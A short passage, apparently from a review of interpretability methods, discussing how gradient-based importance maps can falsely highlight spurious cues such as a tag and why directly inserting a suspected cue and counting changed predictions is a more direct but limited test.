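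Importance methods can also give false alarms, highlighting a cue that the model does not use. When Adebayo and colleagues gave normal models images with the tag, the models did not rely on it, yet their gradient maps had a similarity of 0.41 to 0.81 to the ideal map that highlights only the tag. Bastings and colleagues report precision only for models that had learned the cue, so their figures do not measure how often a strange token would get a high score in a model that ignores it.

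The more direct test for a suspected cue is to add it to inputs and count how many predictions change, as Adebayo and colleagues did to classify their models. For a word, this takes only two forward passes per text. But the test covers only the cues that someone thinks to try, and their "normal" models were tested, and passed, only for the tag, the stripes and the blur.
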